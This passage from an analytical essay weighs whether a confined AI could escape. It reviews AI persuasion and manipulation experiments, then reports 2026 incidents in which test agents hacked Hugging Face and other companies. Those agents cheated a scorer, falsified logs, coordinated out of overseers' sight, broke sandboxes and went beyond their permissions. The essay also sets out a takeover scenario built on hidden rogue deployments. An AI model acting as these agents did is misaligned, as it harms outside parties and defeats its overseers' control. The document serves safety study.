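When instructed to use tactics such as guilt and fear, the model used them in 30 per cent of its replies about public policy, up from 9 per cent, but was not significantly more persuasive on that subject. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. An AI that tries to manipulate people may therefore fail, and a test on one population may not predict how another will respond.

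### Choices against a person's own interest

A choice that leaves a person worse off is a closer parallel to a guard's mistake than harmlessly signing a petition for a cause one supports. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while a partner argued for either the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money by persuading them.

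People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right. That fell by about a ninth, to 62.4 per cent, when a human argued for wrong answers, and by about a fifth, to 55.1 per cent, when Claude did. Most people still rejected most of the wrong answers. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was somewhat better than the humans at misleading people but no better overall.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found larger effects in a trial with 233 people and imaginary dilemmas. In emotional scenarios, such as a conflict with another person, participants switched to a harmful option in 42 per cent of cases after talking with a manipulative AI, compared with 13 per cent after talking with a neutral one. In financial scenarios, the rate with manipulative AIs was about 60 per cent. The paper gives the rate with the neutral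 AI as 28 per cent in one place and 36 per cent in another, but the gap is large either way. Giving the AI a list of established psychological tactics made little difference. Participants had no real money or relationships at stake, so they had less reason to be careful than they would in real life.

People may not notice when an AI is steering them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With an ordinary search engine, 22.4 per cent chose a sponsored title, hardly more than chance. With an AI promoting those titles, 61.2 per cent did. Labelling the titles as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect, and when the AI was told to hide its intent, fewer than one person in ten detected it. The stakes in this experiment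 were small, but an engineer who asks an AI to recommend a software package is in a similar position.

In the experiment closest to a guard's situation, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (*LLM Wardens*, 2026) gave 120 people four tasks with AI assistants, two of which had hidden goals. In one task, an AI helping to build a website tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory, the folder that holds a person's files. Across the four tasks, people without protection did what the hostile AI wanted 65.4 per cent of the time. That figure includes people who would have made the same choice without persuasion.

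The researchers then added a second, weaker AI that watched the conversation and privately warned the user about signs of manipulation, but could not block anything. The hostile AI's success rate fell to 30.4 per cent overall, and by 39 percentage points in the file-access task. The warnings also made people less willing to follow good advice, by about 9 percentage points. When a harmless assistant asked for access to a folder, people who had been warned usually offered narrower access, such as to a single file.

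Nobody had told these participants to guard the files no matter what, and granting permissions is a normal part of working with such an assistant. But that is also how an AI agent usually gets wider access.

The success of the warnings supports the view that humans could refuse to release a capable AI, because it shows that advice from outside the conversation can protect people even when the adviser is less capable than the manipulator. The warnings probably worked partly because they referred to what the AI had just written, whereas the general label "sponsored" did little for the people choosing books. An AI's keepers would also need to know that the adviser was not helping the AI they were guarding.

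Another defence is to make the AI tell the truth. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its power to mislead, later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies. An AI that wanted to escape might ignore an instruction to be accurate, so the finding about corrections is more useful to its keepers, though corrections help only if they arrive before the guard acts.

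### Sympathy for a machine

An AI might also win a guard over by arousing pity, as pinkgothic did to win a box game, pleading that confinement was damaging the AI's mind. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, tested a simple plea in a German laboratory. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent ten minutes with a small humanoid robot and were then told they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them to leave it on and said it was afraid. Thirteen of those 43 left it on, compared with one of the other 42.

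Some of the 13 participants who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were surprised or worried about doing something wrong. A hidden experimenter chose the robot's replies, so the robot itself was not intelligent. The other 30 participants switched it off within a short time without being ordered to. People seem much more willing to act against a robot when instructed to. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants had to give a robot what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. All of them went to the maximum, although they showed compassion for it.

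A guard with clear orders is therefore likely to be harder to persuade than one with a free choice. The guard's attitudes also matter. *It was Tragic* (2025) summarises a 2024 study in which people who liked robots were more likely than people who disliked them to grant a robot's request to stay on rather than switch it off. AI companies presumably employ more people who like robots than people who dislike them.

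One such employee was Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google had asked to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts that he began to suspect LaMDA was sentient while talking with it, and that further conversations convinced him. In June 2022 he published some of the conversations. He also said that he had invited a lawyer to talk with LaMDA because it had asked for one. Google rejected his conclusion, suspended him for breaking its confidentiality rules, and dismissed him in July.

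LaMDA was far weaker than today's models, and nobody had told it to persuade Lemoine of anything. His job was to look for faults in it, which made him something like a guard. His case shows that an insider can take an AI's side against his employer. It also shows that an institution can resist when one of its members is persuaded, since his colleagues did not share his view and LaMDA gained no new access to the world. The outcome might have been different if he had been able to release it by himself and had thought he should.

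The other case involved a whole company, OpenAI. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warm and flattering style, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to VentureBeat, they argued that GPT-4o's tone and emotional responsiveness made it uniquely valuable. OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

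OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o in 2026, announcing on 29 January that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on people trying to recreate the model for themselves. This time OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on the planned date, though software developers could still pay to use it.

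By the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That is 100,000 people for every hundred million users, but it was few enough that OpenAI was willing to disappoint them. The company had given way to an earlier protest by a larger group of paying customers, but it held firm after most of them had switched to other models.

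The GPT-4o case bears on one premise of the escape claim, that people keep the AI running long enough. Users' affection for the model, combined with the income it brought, kept it in ChatGPT for six more months. GPT-4o was not confined and, as far as anyone knows, did not organise the protest. Many of its defenders also had ordinary reasons for wanting to keep a product that suited them. But a company that had to switch off a popular model for safety reasons could expect the same pressure, and rules for guards would not cover the users exerting it.

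### Whether more capable models persuade better

The escape claim is about AI far more capable than any in these experiments, so the trend in persuasiveness matters as much as the current level. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. At that rate, adding another 10 points would take about two million times as much computing power.

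Among the commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5, which was probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved them by 8.6 points and was probably the same size. How developers finish a model's training can therefore matter more than its size. Choosing the most persuasive of several possible replies raised the effect of one small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o.

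The 2026 comparison with experts included newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found an average effect of about 13 points. The March 2025 GPT-4o's effect was slightly smaller, at 11.8 points, but that figure is an average over eight strategies. The newer models were all instructed to provide information, and GPT-4o also did better than its average with that strategy, so the difference isn't evidence that models became more persuasive. Growth is clearer over a longer period, as early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than human communicators, and by 2026 AI was beating champions.

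AI models have become more persuasive, but much more slowly than they have improved at programming or mathematics, and there is no sign yet of a jump. This may be partly because of how persuasion is measured, since someone who starts at 60 on a 100-point scale can move up by only 40 points, however good the argument.

Chalmers imagined a superintelligence that would work out from human psychology exactly what to tell its keepers. In the experiments so far, AI has been more persuasive than humans mainly because it supplied more claims in less time. When it had to write as briefly and slowly as the best humans, it only matched them. Nobody has yet observed the kind of insight into a particular person that Chalmers's argument requires. A much more capable AI might have it, but the trend in these experiments is not evidence that it will.

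### From a survey participant to a guard

In the 2026 comparison with experts, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with the AI. That rate can't be applied to guards deciding whether to release an AI, because participants lost nothing by changing their minds and most had no reason to suspect their partner. A guard knows what the AI wants, has promised to refuse, and could lose a job or cause a disaster by agreeing. None of these experiments tested whether trained people would break a rule they had promised to keep.

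Knowing more about an issue gives people only modest protection against AI persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Expert guards might resist better for other reasons, but their expertise alone is not a good reason to feel reassured.

Other people's opinions can also weaken a guard's resolve. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues gave 165 people moral dilemmas and found that an AI that explained its answers swayed them about as much as a human majority did. If every member of a committee consults the same AI before voting, they could appear to agree independently when the AI has influenced them all.

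The averages are most misleading about the most and least persuadable people. In the quiz experiment, some participants followed Claude's suggestions only 10 per cent of the time and others followed every one. An AI that needs a single accomplice can ignore the people who resist it. If one employee in 200 would give in, a company that lets 1,000 employees talk with the AI has about five such people, and the AI has to find one of them. If the company has a two-person rule, the AI would have to find two who work together.

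A confined AI may also have months to persuade someone, while most of these conversations lasted less than 15 minutes. The effect of repeated contact is uncertain. In the quiz, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question. After people had confidently recognised that Claude was arguing for a wrong answer, they followed its advice 61 per cent of the time, down from 73 per cent. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way.

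A guard who catches an AI lying is therefore likely to become more careful. But Claude's influence did not fall significantly when it argued for correct answers. An AI that planned ahead could earn its guards' trust with months of honest and useful advice, and lie only once, about the request that mattered. Experiments that last a few minutes can't measure how people would respond to that.

### What a decisive test would need

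In the box games, one player acted as a prisoner and tried to persuade another, the guard, to release them. There were very few players, who mostly volunteered and kept their conversations secret. The persuasion experiments have thousands of participants and public results, but none of the participants has anything to guard. A better test would have many people play the guard and would publish the results.

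Researchers would recruit people whose work already involves refusing requests, such as bank security staff or system administrators, and train them as guards. The guards would know that the AI wanted to get out. Each would supervise it for weeks while using it for real work, and would lose a large bonus for giving it forbidden access. The researchers would record what the guards did rather than what they said they would do, including small permissions that added up to a release. Some guards would work alone, and others would have colleagues, a waiting period or a second AI to warn them. For comparison, skilled humans would take the AI's place and try to persuade similar guards.

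The test would have to be large, because a company needs its guards to fail very rarely. If 300 guards all held out, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in a hundred such guards would fail. Even a 1 per cent failure rate would be too high for a company with hundreds of guards, any of whom could release the AI alone. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether the rate was rising.

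As in the box games, a win for the AI would be stronger evidence than a win for the guards, because guards who win might still give in to a more capable AI.

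## AI agents that left their test environments, 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside computers during the companies' own tests. These cases are evidence about breakouts, which the box games and persuasion experiments did not cover. The largest case began at OpenAI and led to an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and data.

### The attack on Hugging Face

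In July, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. It gave each agent a task from a test called ExploitGym. The agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the internet and apart from the other agents. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, to see what the models could do without them.

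ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve honestly, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators, from the evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's own models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

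The agents could install software through a shared, internet-connected service inside OpenAI. On 8 July, agents stuck on impossible tasks found that they could also use it to leave messages for each other. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents were posting. By 13 July about 1,200 had joined, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

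Within four hours the agents had what 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls a universal cheat, a way to work out the flag for any task without solving it. They could have passed by submitting the flags, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check their logs for cheating. But the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their logs and fail any agent that had cheated, so they spent the next few days trying to fool the scorer.

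The agents divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and teams tried to study the scorer, swap the impossible programs for easier ones, and falsify their own logs. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details that users had exposed online. The next morning it found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents left their other projects to help.

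About 700 agents took part. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Most of the agents were looking for information about the scorer.

### Why the agents left

The investigators had an AI classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as having a broader interest in passwords and shared computers, and 21 as trying to help other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications in detail. The agents left the sandbox as a step towards a test score, and none of the categories was a wish to be free of OpenAI.

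A motive of this kind may still be enough for the escape claim, which requires a motive that survives restarts and further training. Each agent's run ended within days, but the project continued without it. The agent that had started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time left. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, so that the remaining agents could learn from them. Many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they were giving up less than it appears.

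Agents had been leaving messages in the same service since May. OpenAI repaired the service in early July, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. But the next day the agents had a new message board and new internet access. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board was in use. It also found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. The model had therefore probably learned from the earlier breakout.

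The agents mostly understood that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned that attacking outside computers was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

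None of the agents told a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six in which an agent considered doing so. Drexler and LeCun had hoped that AI systems could keep one another in check, but these agents were nearly all copies of the same model with the same kind of task. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, had expected any such conspiracy to collapse as soon as one AI reported it. He admitted he was wrong, and suggested that a mixture of unrelated models would be more likely to include one that reported the others.

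Persuading people played almost no part in the attack. Some agents requested access to private datasets, and a few got it. One agent proposed sending the owner of a restricted dataset a polite email asking for access, and invited the other agents to object. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a person outside the sandbox, and the first agent obeyed.

### Who noticed, and what stopped it

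OpenAI staff saw warning signs well before the attack. In late May an internal team watched an agent use the first message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents that were using the board to move through OpenAI's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The leaders who handled the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

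KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and shut the agents out on 13 July. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only on 20 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

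By then a second breakout had happened. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. They then took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers, which set off an alarm, and OpenAI stopped the tests. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights, though it found one more version still running on 29 July.

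The attack on Hugging Face had mostly subsided before Hugging Face locked the agents out. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators' AI had identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an external process killed them, but they don't know what it was. People did regain control, but it is unclear whether they caused these agents to stop.

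OpenAI says its current monitoring software, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had used such monitors on much of its other work but not on these tests. It also found that a model was over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI has an interest in showing that the problem can be fixed, and it made these measurements knowing what to look for. Still, the results are good evidence that the safeguards in July were much weaker than they could have been.

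Checking what the agents had done was also difficult. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had. It often took the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had also falsified small entries as experiments. They wanted to deceive the scorer, but the false entries could also have misled a human guard reading the same logs.

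### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's September paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to conceal anything.

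In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's April system card for Mythos Preview, an early version of the model was told to get out of its sandbox and contact the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an email. Without being asked, the model also posted details of its method on obscure but public websites.

| Case | Reason for leaving | State of the boundary | Human decision |
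|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | To fool a test's scorer | The agents got through flaws that nobody had known about | Nobody approved it, but staff had let an earlier run continue after an alarm |
| Anthropic's four cases | To finish a hacking task | Open by mistake | Nobody meant to connect the models to the internet |
| Mythos Preview's email | To follow an instruction | The model got past it | The test called for an attempt, but not for the public posts |

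Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

The cases in the table have little in common apart from the test setting. Anthropic's four are poor evidence that an AI can break out of a sealed environment, because the models had an internet connection from the start. The argument that humans could simply refuse to release an AI does not fit these cases well either, because nobody at Anthropic had decided to release the models, and the connection was left open by accident.

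METR had already collected 44 incidents of agents misbehaving by the time of the OpenAI attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That count includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' wishes, so it is not a count of breakouts.

### Flawed tests or rogue models

Some computer scientists regard the July attack as a badly run test, not a rebellion. "Was this really running amok? No," the security expert Alan Woodward told Scientific American. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois thought OpenAI had relied on a single judgement of the model's intentions at the start of the test, and that it should have reconsidered whether to continue each time the model gained a new ability. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the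 security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had run the models without their safety filters, which left nothing to stop them from trying to get out.

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI safety group Palisade Research, stresses that the models knew they were not meant to leave. The transcripts support this, at least for the agents whose reasoning the investigators examined. Unanswerable test questions do not excuse the agents, just as they would not excuse a human employee who broke into another company to pass an exam.

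Both views can be right, since the test was flawed and the agents knowingly went beyond it. The disagreement matters a great deal for deciding what to fix. It matters less for the claim that a capable AI would escape if it wanted to, because that claim already assumes the motive. An agent has to get through the same barriers whether it leaves to pass a test or because it hates being confined.

In May, an agent with a biology task left the first request for help on the earlier message board, because it needed a data file it could not reach. Developers therefore can't just isolate their hacking tests and worry less about the rest. Cotra suspects that impossible tasks do more to cause this behaviour than hacking tasks do. If she is right, the problem extends to ordinary use, because customers also ask for things that can't be done. The investigators could not test her suspicion by repeating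 the experiment, because OpenAI had locked the research model away.

In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at the university, connects the attack to competition between companies, which he says have little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. He explains that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless their developers train them not to. Vinge made a similar argument in 1993, but about how competition affects the decision to release an AI, not how well companies contain it.

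### Cotra's warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was much more alarmed. Writing for herself and not for METR, she said the attack felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

She reasoned that the earlier cheating had usually involved one agent and a short-term trick, such as editing the tests that graded its work. In July more than a thousand agents had worked together for days on ambitious projects and had tried to hide the evidence from the scorer. Another jump of that size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try to set up what she calls a rogue deployment, a group of agents running on the company's own computers without its knowledge. In August she thought agents would probably be capable of this within six months, by the end of February 2027.

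The later steps would take longer. The hidden agents could recruit each new model as the company trained it, and weaken the systems that might reveal them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gain control of the company, and eventually of governments and armies that depended on its models.

Cotra's "halfway" is a personal impression, since nobody has a scale for the distance to a takeover. Her forecast about rogue deployments is more useful because events could prove it wrong. The forecast rests partly on a judgement about what held the July agents back. In the period she studied, they lacked the permissions to launch new agents and had fixed budgets. She thinks the agents that took over part of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July may have had the necessary access.

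In her view, the most reassuring fact is that the agents hardly thought about people. On 19 July they were so conspicuous after gaining control that OpenAI's security staff soon shut them down. But she suspects they planned against an automated scorer only because the paper they had read described one. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if it had described human inspectors, they would probably have made equally ambitious plans to deceive humans.

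That seems plausible, because the same models can discuss human relationships in detail as chatbots, but it is still a guess, since nobody has run the experiment. The agents were also less formidable than one might expect from so many, because they interfered with one another's work, acted on bad predictions and sometimes crashed their own runs. During the period the investigators studied, the agents looked for a general way to fool the scorer but never found one.

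### A door that nobody opened

These events were breakouts rather than full escapes, although "escape" is a common word for them, as in AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI's agents operated other companies' machines remotely, while the models themselves ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. For nine days after the first breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know that it needed to.

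Cotra's rogue deployment would be harder to classify. The developer could not find the hidden agents, but it could still stop them by switching off every computer it owned. A company that ran its business on those computers would be very reluctant to shut them down because of a suspicion.

The July attack contradicts the simplest form of the restraint reply, which holds that a confined AI stays confined until a person releases it. Hundreds of agents attacked another company although nobody had agreed to release them, so a guard who refused every request would not have stopped them. The sandbox was far from the strictest possible, since it contained a service with an internet connection, but OpenAI had tested it and believed it was secure.

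The number of agents probably helped them escape. If each agent had an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 20,000 running at once would succeed is about 86 per cent, and a shared message board lets the rest follow it. The claim that a capable AI would "eventually" escape can therefore mean within days when a developer runs many copies in parallel.

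Defenders of restraint can answer that people passed up several chances to stop the tests. OpenAI staff could have ended the run on 27 June, or waited longer before resuming on 7 July. The company has since changed its rules so that when its monitoring system raises one of the most serious alarms, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This form of restraint applies to keeping an AI running, which people have to decide on much more often than releasing it.

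Developers can test a model without releasing it, but not without running it. They test hacking ability to learn which models are too dangerous to release and what safeguards the others need. People can refuse to release a dangerous AI only if they recognise the danger first, but in 2026 AI agents broke out during the tests meant to reveal it. Better isolation and tests without impossible tasks would reduce the risk of breakouts.

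In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the developers kept or regained control of their models. This is weak evidence of whether they could control an AI that was trying to resist them, because these agents were mostly trying to finish a task and made only slight efforts to hide from people. Some safety researchers now design precautions for models whose goal is to escape.
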